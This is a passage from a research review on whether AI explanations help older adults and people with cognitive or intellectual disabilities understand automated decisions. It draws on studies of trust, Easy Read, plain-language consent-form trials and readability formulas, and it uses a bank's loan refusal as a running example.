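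The participants were also well educated: 19 of the 23 had degrees, and the researchers chose people who were comfortable reading illustrated stories. These participants may not want the same things as a retired labourer who left school at 14. Even among people of similar age, not everyone wants simple explanations. *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps* found that older Americans preferred explanations with references over simplified summaries, because leaving out the sources seemed dishonest to them. A short explanation with the option to ask for more might suit both groups, and several of the people who discussed Rosey asked for that.

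### Tone and evidence

A later experiment by Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) suggests that tone can affect older people's trust even when the facts stay the same. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, 140 Americans with an average age of 66 listened to a fictional voice assistant called Robin. Some heard a warm version, and others heard a blunt, enthusiastic or terse one. For example, both the warm and the blunt Robin mentioned that the bin was full and that someone was in the kitchen. The warm one added that a reminder might be helpful, while the blunt one ordered the listener to take the rubbish out.

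People who heard the warm version trusted Robin more, and said they would rely on it more, than people who heard the blunt version. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the warm version would have given the higher trust rating about two times in three. The groups did not differ clearly in how intelligent they thought Robin was. The experiment had no neutral version, so bluntness may have lowered trust rather than warmth raising it.

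Better evidence raised trust only slightly. On a five-point scale, explanations based on current sensor readings scored an average of 0.10 points higher for trust than explanations based on earlier conversations. The gain was 0.31 points when Robin was terse, but zero when it was enthusiastic. Lively wording may distract listeners from the evidence, or it may make any explanation sound good enough.

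Robin never made a mistake in the stories, and participants only said how much they would rely on it. A company that wanted customers to accept its decisions could use these results to choose a friendlier tone without improving the decisions. A warm letter refusing a loan might make an older customer feel respected but also less likely to question a mistake.

### Does their trust follow the system's accuracy?

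Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults*, a news item about the Rosey interviews, concludes that older people are unlikely to trust voice assistants that don't give clear explanations. The interviews can't show this because participants heard an explanation with every reminder and alert, so they had no unexplained version to compare, and they rated usefulness rather than trust. The item also says that the participants lived alone, but they lived with partners.

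A similar claim about financial decisions has even less evidence. Allahvirdi, Zahabi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Use in Financial Decisions*, surveyed 39 people with an average age of 63 and concluded that they would be willing to use AI if someone clearly explained its benefits. But the respondents didn't see any explanations in the survey, and explaining a system's benefits is closer to advertising than to giving reasons for a decision. More respondents distrusted AI for financial advice (41%) than trusted it (30%).

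Explanations are only part of what older people say would earn their trust in AI. *Trust Formation in Healthcare AI* (Celik, Kulla and Stypinska, 2025) describes a German workshop on healthcare AI where older participants wanted to know how a system reaches its decisions and whose data its developers trained it on. They also wanted human supervision, clear accountability, strict regulation, and a chance to get used to AI in situations where little was at stake. Most of these give people reasons to trust a system without having to judge each explanation themselves.

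#### Older shoppers in South Korea

Real explanations can produce trust that people have little reason for. *Clarifying or Complicating?* followed 20 people aged 60 and over as they used NAVER Shopping, South Korea's largest shopping site, and said aloud what they were thinking. The site offered three kinds of explanation:

- **Why it recommended a product.** Reasons based on the shopper's own behaviour often made the recommendations clearer.
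- **How the system works in general.** These descriptions sometimes led to blind trust and sometimes to suspicion.
- **What the site believed about the shopper.** People could edit this profile, which gave them a sense of control but also made some feel watched.

Shoppers can check a reason based on what they have looked at and bought, but they can't check a general description of an algorithm, only decide whether to believe it. This may be why the general descriptions pushed people towards either extreme. The study was small, all of its participants already shopped online regularly, and a poor recommendation does much less harm than a wrongly refused loan. Still, it is one of the few studies of older people using explanations from a working system.

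#### A better test of trust

Explanations can make people trust an AI assistant more without making them safer. Suppose an older man rates his trust in the assistant's advice at 3 out of 5, whether the advice is right or wrong. With explanations, his rating rises to 4 in both cases, but he is no better at telling good advice from bad. The explanations would help him only if they led him to trust right advice more than wrong advice.

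Average trust by age is little help in understanding this gap, and studies differ on which age group trusts technology more. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reviews earlier studies, including some in which younger people were more trusting of voice assistants and others in which older people were more trusting of self-driving cars and customer service chatbots. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey run on social media, trust in AI averaged 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. People with better digital skills trusted AI more, so the difference between age groups may partly reflect familiarity. Low trust leads people to reject good advice as well as bad.

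One encouraging result comes from *When AI Persuades* (2026), in which misleading explanations reduced trust most among people aged 65 and over and hardly at all among those aged 18 to 24. The older group was small, and lower trust doesn't prove that they rejected the wrong answers, but it is consistent with their checking the explanations against what they already knew.

Other evidence suggests that people who are unfamiliar with AI are more easily misled by it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled people without experience of AI in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for people with experience. Written explanations misled the inexperienced group most often. Older people are less likely to have used AI, so this could affect more of them. But the experiment compared levels of experience rather than ages, and among people new to AI, a 70-year-old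 may know much more about the subject of the advice than a 20-year-old.

Experiments on adults in general give little reason to expect explanations alone to solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues tested 406 online workers and 27 journalists in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024). Written explanations helped the online workers judge news stories more accurately. Explanations also increased trust in the system, but they could lead the online workers to trust it blindly when it was wrong.

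In the study of toxic comments, Nimmo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between how well people understood the system and how much they trusted it. Trust also did not vary clearly with age. A bank's older customers could therefore trust its explanations as much as younger customers do while understanding them less.

MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* lists as an open question how common too much and too little trust are at different ages. To study how explanations affect this, researchers could give people in their seventies and eighties a mix of right and wrong AI advice, with explanations for a randomly chosen half of the participants. They would count how often each half rejected each kind of advice. If they also measured working memory, eyesight, schooling and experience with AI, they could begin to see whether an older person who missed a mistake needed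 a shorter message or a better introduction to what the system does.

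## Do they help people with cognitive disabilities?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment seems to have given people with a cognitive disability an AI system's reasons for a decision and then measured how well they understood them. The closest studies tested communication aids, chatbot advice and signals on driverless cars.

Reviews have found little relevant research, but they mostly focused on sensory disabilities. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues, 2024) kept four of 727 papers from a search centred on sight loss. Three were discussions, and the fourth described a system without clear tests on users. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) kept ten of 2,936 papers on accessibility in a search about sensory disabilities. Peixoto and colleagues found that experiments on AI explanations rarely include disabled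 people.

Developers often guess how well their systems work for neurodivergent users. In interviews for *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), one maker of human-like AI expected their system to be "super, super friendly" for these users because it handled spelling mistakes and gave simple replies. None of the developers who offered such views had studied neurodivergent users directly.

### How much a person needs to understand

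*Explainable AI for all* (Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three questions. How explainable should a system be? What level of understanding can a particular person reach, and what kind of explanation would help them reach it? How can engineers build a system that produces that explanation?

They compare this to a pole vault. The situation sets the height of the bar, the person is the vaulter, the explanation is the pole, and the AI system has to make the pole. Even the best explanation won't get every person over the bar in every situation, but some situations set a low bar.

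Tielman and colleagues base how much a system should explain on what is at stake, so one that recommends a song has less to explain than one that recommends a medical treatment. How much an explanation needs to convey also depends on what the person wants to do with it. The refused loan applicant can notice that the bank has the wrong balance just by recognising that a figure isn't hers. To plan her next application, she has to understand that $14,000 would have been enough this time but might not be next year. Judging whether the bank's rule is fair requires her to think about how it treats people she has never met. Someone with an intellectual disability might be able to do only the first of these and still get a wrong refusal overturned.

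Tielman and colleagues use two invented users to illustrate what they hope for. Mary, a student with a reading disability, visits a museum with an app that talks to her. She wants to know which of her data it uses but doesn't care how it plans her route. When the app simplifies a fact in a way that may make it slightly wrong, it warns her and offers the fuller version. John, aged 50, has an intellectual disability and quickly forgets what he is told. His diet app gives better advice if he shares more data, and he finds that trade-off hard to weigh alone. The app therefore writes separate explanations for him, his family and his doctors, and regularly reminds him what they decided together.

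Both apps would need to recognise when a simplification is wrong or a point is too hard for the user, but no test has shown that a system can do this. People easily get simplification wrong too. In the paper's loan example, the "plain language" explanation for an ordinary applicant begins "If co-signer with credit rating over 750", which has no verb and assumes that the reader knows two banking terms.

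Most AI research for people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities has built assistants that don't explain themselves. Tielman and colleagues mention a coach that teaches skills such as online banking to people with low literacy but can't explain its teaching.

### A driverless car at the kerb

The closest experiment with people who have an intellectual disability is about crossing the road. Driverless cars have no driver for pedestrians to make eye contact with, so researchers have proposed external lights and sounds to show that the car will stop.

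Haimerl, Colley and Riener (2022), in *Evaluation of Common External Communication Concepts of Automated Vehicles*, recruited 64 people with an intellectual disability through sheltered workshops in Germany, and 56 people without an intellectual disability. Everyone watched four 12-second animations of a car slowing down for them. The car had no signal, a green light on the front, a pulsing electronic sound, or both the light and the sound. After each video, participants rated it by choosing a face from a row that ran from unhappy to happy, and answered yes or no to whether they would cross. Workshop staff helped those who needed it. After the researchers dropped incomplete answers, 53 people remained in each group.

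The paper reports odds, so the shares in this table are rough estimates worked out from its statistical model.

| Signal | Would cross, without intellectual disability | Would cross, with intellectual disability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% |
| Sound | 67% | 70% |
| Light | 90% | 90% |
| Light and sound | 94% | 80% |

The light helped both groups. Compared with no signal, light and sound together raised willingness to cross by about 27 points among people without an intellectual disability but by only about 5 points among people with one, a statistically significant difference.

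The ratings barely showed this. People with an intellectual disability rated the practical quality of the combined light and sound signal slightly below that of the light alone (6.20 vs. 6.33 out of 7), while the other group rated it slightly above (5.98 vs. 5.94). The researchers asked two people who had rated signals well why they would not cross. Both found the signals simple and understandable but felt unsafe, and neither could explain why they would cross for the light alone but not for the light and sound.

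Haimerl and colleagues suspect that two signals at once put too much strain on working memory. Alternatively, the sound may have been a bad choice. It was meant to convey danger or caution but was paired with a green light, and some participants heard it as a warning. A person who stays on the kerb because the sound resembles an alarm has not necessarily misunderstood the message.

The experiment didn't test whether participants understood the signal, because the researchers told them before each video that it meant the car would give way. The signal also showed what the car would do without giving reasons, which makes it closer to a disclosure than an explanation.

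These results show that adding a voice and pictures to a letter may not help everyone, so a bank should test each one separately before combining them. It also can't assume that customers who rate an explanation highly will act on it. The bank would also need more than a letter. The researchers recorded the reading ability of 43 participants with an intellectual disability. Of these, 29 could read connected sentences, 12 could read only single words and two could not read, even though the workshops had selected people who could follow the task.

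### When a person can't check the facts

Suppose a blind woman photographs a tin, and an app says it contains tomato soup. The app could explain this with a heat map of the parts of the photo it relied on, but she couldn't see the map. It could tell her that the label is red, but she couldn't check that. Choudhury argues that people who can't perceive what the system is describing can't tell whether its explanation is right, and so can't contest its errors.

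Whether this argument about the senses extends to cognitive disability depends on what the person has to check. A man with an intellectual disability probably knows his address and whether he has a job, so he can correct the bank if it gets either wrong. He may not know his balance if his sister manages the account. A woman with dementia might read that she missed a payment in March and be unable to remember whether she did, which leaves her in much the same position as the woman with the tin. A man with aphasia may see that the bank has made a mistake but struggle to say so.

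The bank's reasoning is harder to check than its facts. No applicant, with or without a disability, can inspect it directly. For example, applicants can't see the records of past customers that a lending system learned from.

Knowledge of the subject can partly make up for this. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision people found AI output easiest to check when they already knew something about the topic. One caught a wrong measurement this way, although the system had not flagged any uncertainty. Choudhury wants developers to identify which parts of a description users can verify with their other senses. A bank could similarly begin its explanation with facts that a customer can check against a document at home, such as a payslip.

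### Memory, language, attention and literal reading

Memory loss affects which reasons a person can check. The people interviewed about the home robot Rosey, about half of whom had mild cognitive impairment, liked explanations such as "You told me yesterday that you felt sore." Someone who can't remember yesterday has to take this on trust. A man can look at a pillbox, though, and Mathur and colleagues include such objects in their framework of what an assistant could mention. The framework is a proposal, and it builds on a longer effort to explain AI to this group that includes Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did You Say That?*

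A person with dementia may understand the letter and later forget it, so researchers testing it would also have to question her again at least a day after she read it.

Many people with dementia will also be new to AI. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026) surveyed 286 older people in the UK, including 87 with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. Across the whole sample, 98% used web search and 14% used generative AI, with mistrust and lack of knowledge among the main barriers. The survey didn't cover explanations, and because it was online, it probably missed people with more advanced dementia.

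People with aphasia may quickly spot an AI mistake if they can see it. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) describes a communication aid that turned their words into AI-generated pictures. When one person entered "soup", it produced a picture of a book labelled "noun". Such errors reduced users' trust, as they should. But these users knew what they had meant to say, whereas an applicant refused by a bank's AI system doesn't know what the system did. A picture of the system's reasons therefore wouldn't expose a mistake as plainly.

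Readers with dyslexia may have to work hard to reach a correct answer. A specialist consulted for *Beyond Simplification* (2026), which is about school texts, noted that dyslexic readers may understand an idea but need more time to decode the words. The researchers concluded that tests should also measure time and effort. A customer who needs half an hour to read a refusal letter may get the same quiz score as one who needs two minutes, but is less likely to open the next letter.

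ADHD and some brain injuries make it hard to stay focused on a long message. In a study by the British financial regulator, participants caught wrong data slightly more often when the explanation had one row instead of six. The benefit might be larger for someone who loses focus halfway through.

Intellectual disability can make it harder to ask for an explanation than to understand one. Weijers, Ooms and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability*, found that children understood the wording of an AI chatbot's answers well but struggled to phrase their own questions. Adults may be better at this, but if they aren't, they will often not use a right to an explanation that they have to request.

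#### When an explanation makes bias look reasonable

Autistic people took part in a study of advice from language models, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 345,000 answers from six models, all since superseded, to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance.

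The researchers showed 11 autistic adults bar charts of these shifts, and many assumed that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending. They judged the advice more kindly after reading a model's own explanation, which mentioned the autistic person's comfort. One said, "I jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality." But the explanation didn't change the pattern in the charts, which showed what the models did across thousands of answers, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its advice.

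Another participant suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism, then comparing the answers. This counterfactual test is a better check because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own answers. Loan applicants usually can't resubmit a form with one fact changed, although a bank could let them.

Wohn and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the explanations or took them literally. Some autistic people read literally and could reasonably take "With $14,000 in your account, you would have got the loan" as a promise for next time, so the bank should add that it doesn't guarantee a future loan.

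### Why the usual tests mislead

If a researcher asks a man with an intellectual disability whether he understood why a bank refused him, a "yes" may be weak evidence that he did. Psychologists have long described a tendency among people with intellectual disabilities to agree with the questioner, which *Questioning the answer* summarises as "if in doubt, say yes". According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, some people also tend to choose the last option they hear, and biased answers become more likely as questions get harder.

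*Questioning the answer* describes research suggesting that apparent agreement by people with intellectual disabilities may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who answers. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* also argues that interviewers may contribute to the errors. A person may also say yes to an official just to end the conversation.

Researchers can estimate how many people say yes out of habit by asking two opposite questions. Suppose a bank refuses some customers because their balance was too low. Of these customers, 40% know the reason, and another 42% don't know it but say yes to any question. Then 82% will say yes to "Was your balance too low?", but only 42% will say yes to "Was your balance too high?" Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the 40% who understood, provided that the habit of agreeing is equally strong for both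 questions. "Too high" is better than "not too low" because negative wording is harder to follow.

Rating scales are also a problem. Many studies of AI explanations use seven-point scales, but experts consulted for *Self-Report Stress Measures to Assess Stress in Adults With Mild Intellectual Disabilities* recommended three options for people with a moderate to mild disability and five for those with a mild disability or borderline intellectual functioning. Replacing numbers with faces may not solve this, since some participants and carers in the driverless car study worried that not everyone would understand the faces.

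Asking a carer instead creates a different error, because carers and relatives are less accurate about a person's thoughts and feelings than the person is, according to evidence cited by Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022) in *The adaptation of self-report measures*. A sister who knows that her brother missed a payment still can't see whether he understood the letter about it. Carers who help a person answer can also influence the answers, and in the car study the helpers were staff responsible for the participants' work.

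### Asking people to retell it

A better test is to have people explain the information in their own words. Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility*, with 20 Dutch adults who had a mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning. They were testing a questionnaire about everyday skills, not AI.

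Interviewers read the instructions aloud, asked each person to repeat them in their own words, and counted how many of ten points the person got right. They also asked follow-up questions, such as what the word "deadline" means. A co-researcher with an intellectual disability had the interviewers replace the answer "I don't know" with "This question is difficult", so that the fault lay with the question.

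The team then simplified the wording, split each answer into two steps and added photographs. Seven of the eight people they consulted preferred photographs to drawings or symbols. Pictures of glasses, from empty for "never" to full for "always", didn't help. At least three months later, participants understood the new version better, and their answers agreed more closely with their carers'. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The carers had also received the new wording, which could have changed their answers.

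A bank could score its refusal letter in the same way, looking for five points: the refusal, the low balance, the $14,000, the right to a review and the deadline. The interviews took 42 to 98 minutes, and one participant dropped out because of the stress, so the bank's test would need to be much shorter.

Scoring also has to separate wrong answers from uninformative ones. Researchers developing the Person Experiences Interview Survey, a questionnaire about mental health services, sorted open answers by whether they fitted the question's intended meaning fully, partly or not at all. They put answers of only "yes" or "no", even after prompting, in a separate category for limited information. Under this rule, the man who told the researcher that he understood his refusal would have to say something about it to get credit.

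People who find speaking difficult need another way to answer. In *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with people who have an intellectual disability, researchers printed "Yes", "Somewhat" and "No" on separate cards. Someone with aphasia could point to a card, or to the incorrect line in a letter.

Researchers have mostly developed these methods with people whose disability is mild or moderate. The 2022 review by Kooijmans and colleagues drew 161 recommendations from 49 studies, which usually excluded people with more severe disabilities. An adult who doesn't use words can still have benefits cut because of an AI system's output, and neither a retelling test nor a set of cards would show what that person had understood.

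## Do plain language and Easy Read make information understood?

Plain language has improved understanding in several trials, mostly when the writers also cut and reorganised the document. Researchers have yet to show that Easy Read does the same for people with intellectual disabilities. Nearly all the evidence comes from health leaflets and from consent forms for medical research. None of it comes from explanations of AI decisions, so a bank can only estimate how far it applies to a refusal letter.

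### Two formats, many rulebooks

A plain language letter to the refused loan applicant would look ordinary and use everyday words, active sentences and short paragraphs. An Easy Read version would have large print, plenty of white space, very short sentences and pictures to support the text, and perhaps a note explaining the word "balance". *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language* (Meltzer, Barnes and Wehbe, 2025) describes the audience for plain language as the whole population, with particular attention to people who struggle with dense text.

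*Easy-to-Read*, a survey of research on Easy Read, traces the format to People First, a disability rights movement of the 1970s. Charities, health services, government departments and private companies now produce it, but they don't agree on how. Meltzer and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 12 Australian organisations that make simplified information. Some organisations wrote at the level of the first two years of school, but more wrote at the level of years six to nine. Those with the simplest texts tended to want people to read them alone. Those with harder texts mostly assumed that a support person would explain them to the reader, and some deliberately included new words for the reader to learn. Some thought "Easy English" was simpler than Easy Read, while others used the two terms for the same thing.

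A bank that orders "an Easy Read version" of its refusal letter could therefore get either kind, so a customer who lives alone might receive a letter written to be read with someone's help.

### What reviews of Easy Read have found

The most recent review, *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026), found 29 studies published since 2006, all but three from the UK. The median study included seven people with intellectual disabilities, and the largest 60. In 22 of the studies, the researchers recruited whoever was convenient and had no control group or no test beforehand.

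Studies of seven people can't show much. Suppose seven people take a quiz before and after reading a leaflet, and six improve while one gets worse. If the leaflet made no difference, and each person's score was equally likely to rise or fall, a result at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. The result would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance only if all seven scores moved in the same direction.

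Fourteen of the 29 studies had something to report on whether Easy Read works. Most relied on interviews, focus groups or observation, and people with intellectual disabilities and health staff often said that the material improved understanding or confidence. Only four were experiments that tested knowledge:

- Rowlands tested people individually. They gave more correct answers after reading Easy Read alone, and scored higher still when someone helped them.
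- Dam and colleagues found that people who read with help got every answer right. But they hadn't tested anyone beforehand, so the participants may have known the answers already.
- A 2018 trial, whose first author is also called Wilson, did test people beforehand. Their knowledge and skills improved significantly, and the gain in knowledge lasted for another six months. Support persons were present during and after the trial, however, so their help could explain the gain.
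- Buell ran a randomised trial with 60 people and found no significant gain.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that none of the 29 studies showed that the Easy Read material directly led to a significant gain in knowledge or a change in behaviour. No study reported a change in any objective measure of physical health.

Chinn and Homeyard (2016) reached much the same conclusion in an earlier review, *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities*. They read 42 papers and found limited evidence that accessible health information had any effect. They thought information tailored to one person was more likely to meet that person's needs than a leaflet written for everyone. The review also included a few papers on voting, criminal justice and consent to research, which have more in common with a loan refusal than diabetes advice does.

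Easy Read has become more common since then, particularly in British health care, where public bodies have a legal duty to make their information accessible. The evidence has grown more slowly, mainly through Buell's trial and several studies that measured how hard Easy Read texts are to read.

### A trial of simpler wording

*An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell, 2019) recruited adults with intellectual disabilities through day services in the east of England. Participants had to be able to read beginner-level text, which ruled out 12 people. The 60 participants each read one of two booklets on food and health, both about 280 words long.

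Both booklets had an Easy Read layout and, as far as possible, the same pictures. They differed only in wording, with one at the level of an American fourth-grader, aged eight or nine, and the other at university level. Buell had modelled them on the simplest and hardest of about 40 Easy Read documents from England's Department of Health, so the hard booklet was about as difficult as material the government had published as Easy Read.

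The researcher also went through each booklet with half of its readers, using a script. The script included a summary, an explanation of each page, an example of a question someone might ask, and an example of what the advice might lead to. Everyone then answered eight questions, worth 28 points in total. The first was which foods give you energy. The last was what someone with a broken arm should eat, so participants had to apply what they had read. The table shows the average scores.

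| | With the researcher's explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wording | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| Complex wording | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Readers of the simple booklet scored 1.7 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about four. With 30 people reading each booklet, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about three and a half points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from simpler wording. The researcher's explanation made a difference of less than half a point.

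The participants' own language ability was a much better guide to their scores. Vocabulary accounted for about 47% of the variation, and reading comprehension for about 34%. After adjusting for vocabulary, Buell found that among people who were given the explanation, those with the simple booklet did significantly better than those with the complex one. Listening to someone while struggling with a hard text may have given the group with the complex booklet more to process. The finding came from a follow-up comparison within a small trial, so it needs repeating.

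The trial can't settle whether Easy Read works, though Wilson and colleagues count it among the evidence. It compared simple with complex wording in an Easy Read layout, and no participant read an ordinary leaflet. The simple booklet may also have been too hard, since the participants' average reading age was about seven, below the level of either text. They had to answer from memory, so some may have understood a page and then forgotten it.

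### Easy Read that is hard to read

A text's reading age is the youngest age at which a typical reader is likely to understand it. Dodd, Rowland and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the small print* that guidance suggests a reading age of 11 for health information in general. Wilson and colleagues cite research that suggests a reading age of 8 for Easy Read.

Many texts labelled Easy Read miss both targets. Two of the studies in the review found an average reading age of 13 to 14, and Rowlands found university-level scores in two samples. Only one research team described a text with a reading age of eight. Someone who struggles with a standard leaflet could ask for the Easy Read version and get one too hard for the average adult.

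The papers in the review mention 20 different guidance documents, and nine of the 21 papers that describe how their material was developed mention none. This makes Easy Read difficult to evaluate, since the materials studied may have little in common except the label. Thirteen studies involved people with intellectual disabilities in writing or checking the material, but only three described working with them from start to finish.

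Some of the guidance may also be wrong. England's Department of Health told writers that repetition is better than variety, but Buell describes an experiment by Fajardo and colleagues in which students with intellectual disabilities understood Easy Read texts less well when the same nouns and verbs kept recurring. Sutherland and Isherwood's review found little evidence that pictures improve understanding, and Hurtado and colleagues found that pictures can make some readers work harder.

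In another experiment by Fajardo and colleagues, familiar linking words, such as "because" and "so", helped readers with intellectual disabilities draw conclusions from a text, while using more common words in general made no significant difference. This experiment matters more for AI explanations because a reason links a fact to a decision. Splitting "We said no because your balance was low" into "Your balance was low. We said no." follows the usual advice to keep sentences short, but the new version no longer states that the low balance was the reason.

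### Reading it with someone

People with intellectual disabilities often say a support person is the most useful part of Easy Read. In 16 of the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, participants valued having someone go through the material with them, and in three they said the leaflet was not enough without a conversation.

Tests of understanding gave less consistent results. Rowlands found higher scores with help overall, but in 17% of cases the help made understanding worse. Buell found no significant effect. Chinn observed health appointments in which support persons sometimes slanted the message or gave advice nobody had asked for. For example, a brother reading a bank's refusal letter aloud might advise his sister to save up before she has had a chance to notice that the bank has her balance wrong.

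The quality of the conversation may explain some of the variation. The researcher in Buell's trial had to follow a script, couldn't relate the booklet to participants' lives, and found that most of them just listened. Alfassi and colleagues had more success with a method in which the reader and helper repeatedly discuss a text. With a refusal letter, a support person could take out the latest bank statement and ask, "Is this number the same as that one?" This would involve the reader more than an explanation would, and it could reveal an error.

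Newman, Fisher and Trollor (2023) interviewed 49 people, most of them staff, for *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*. Those who used Easy Read all said it helped people understand. Four participants with intellectual disabilities liked being able to read more for themselves, but most people used it with support, as a prompt for questions and a source of shared words. If that is its main use, testing how well someone understands the document without help will miss some of its value. Such a test is still needed for letters that people may have to read on their own.

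### Plain language in larger trials

Trials of plain language are much bigger, and they suggest that shorter words and sentences are not enough. *The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) gave 2,235 Australian adults information about sciatica and knee arthritis, written at four reading levels from the eighth year of school to the second year of university. The versions differed in word and sentence length and a few added bullet points, but had the same content, tone and overall length.

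People understood all four versions about equally well. Their average scores, out of 14, were 9.0 for the easiest version and 9.1 for the hardest, a negligible difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. They also didn't find the easier versions significantly easier to read.

Simplifying consent forms has produced better results. These forms tell patients what a medical study involves and, like a bank's letters, are often long and legalistic, with standard paragraphs that the writer can't remove. Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, rewrote parts of a consent form for a cancer trial and tested both versions on 192 adults in the US state of Georgia. The average score rose from 61% to 70%. About 53% of participants did better with the simplified version, and 15% did worse.

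Feinberg and colleagues report an effect size of 0.68, which is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied from person to person. Most trials divide by the spread of people's scores instead, which here gives about 0.5. That is still respectable for a change that requires only some editing.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), 334 American adults read one of three forms describing the same stroke study. The original form was 21 pages. The medium form was 14 pages, with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and a timeline of visits. The short form was three pages. Readers of the medium form answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for the original and 69% for the short form. The short form had the lowest reading grade of the three, but its readers understood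 no more than readers of the original.

Between 93% and 96% of each group felt well informed, including the group that had read the original and got a third of the answers wrong.

The largest trial, *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017), tested two forms on 4,229 people with HIV who were deciding whether to join a treatment study. The concise form was less than a third as long as the standard one. About four in five people in both groups knew that chance would decide which treatment they got, and the groups' total scores did not differ significantly. But clinic staff also talked people through the study, which could have made up for the weaknesses of the longer form, and the concise form's reading grade was only slightly lower, at 9.2 compared with 10.3.

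Plain language also improved adults' understanding of health recommendations in a trial by Sayfi, Charide and Elliott, *A multimethods randomized trial found that plain language versions improved adults understanding*. The gains across these trials came from rewriting that did more than shorten words. Writers removed repetition, left out technical detail and put risks in tables. A bank probably won't make its refusal letter much easier to understand just by running it through a readability checker and replacing "insufficient" with "too low".

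### Do the weakest readers gain as much?

The trials give little reason to expect plain language to help poor readers most, so it may raise average understanding without narrowing the gap between poor and good readers. In the table, the first reading grade is for the most difficult version, and the second is for the simplified version that readers understood best or, in the Australian trial, the easiest version.

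| Trial | Reading grade | Correct answers | Weaker or less educated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac and colleagues | 14 → 8 | 65% → 64% | No gain for them either |
| Feinberg and colleagues | 12.3 → 8.2 | 61% → 70% | Gained about as much as others |
| Emanuel and colleagues | 10.7 → 6.0 | 66% → 79% | No greater understanding reported |
| Grady and colleagues | 10.3 → 9.2 | 82% → 80% (one question) | Education did not change the result |

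The most hopeful result is from Georgia, where Feinberg and colleagues used a vocabulary test as a rough measure of reading skill and found no sign that the benefit depended on it. On a 15-point test, people with a fairly weak vocabulary (one standard deviation below average) gained about 0.1 points more than average readers, though the true difference could be anything from about 0.4 points less to 0.6 points more. The average gain was 1.4 points, so weaker readers probably did benefit, but they stayed about as far behind average readers as before.

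In the Australian trial, Mac and colleagues asked people to read a made-up medicine label and answer four questions about it. Those who got at least two wrong later scored about two points lower on the main test than those who got none wrong, which is a large gap. Rewriting the text for the main test from university level to eighth-grade level did not change it.

Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither improved nor worsened understanding among the less educated participants in the American trial. But only 36 people who read that form had a high school education or less, so the trial could have been too small to detect a real gain.

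Even these participants probably read better than many people who would get a bank's letter. All the trials except the HIV trial took place online, and the Australian trial tested no text below an eighth-grade level. The HIV trial showed no gain. It is the best evidence on people with little schooling, because 29% of its participants had not finished high school and staff could read the questions aloud.

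Researchers have long neglected this question. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* examined 97 trials, published up to 2010, of material that helps patients choose a treatment. Only two deliberately recruited more people with lower literacy, and only two reported results by literacy level.

### What a reading grade measures

Regulators and writers like readability formulas because a computer can apply them in seconds. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

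Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a bank tells a customer, "Your application was declined because the model assigned a negative contribution to your credit utilisation ratio." This sentence has 16 words and 35 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (35 ÷ 16) − 15.59, or about 16.5, which is roughly the reading level of someone finishing a university degree.

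A plainer version is "You use most of the credit you have. That is the main reason we said no." This also has 16 words, but it has two sentences and 18 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × (18 ÷ 16) − 15.59, or about 0.8, which is the first year of school. Splitting it into two sentences lowers the grade by about three, and using shorter words lowers it by more than twelve.

The second version is easier. But the formula ignores word order, so it would give the same 0.8 to "Have you credit the of most use you. No said we reason main the is that." It would also give 0.8 to "You use none of the credit you have," followed by the same second sentence, even though that reason would be false.

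The formula also doesn't measure whether a reader knows a word. "We can call in the debt if you breach a term" scores 0.5, lower than the plain version, because every word has one syllable. A customer could read it aloud and still not know what "call in", "breach" or "term" means here. "Your January electricity bill is missing" scores over 14, though most customers would understand it at once.

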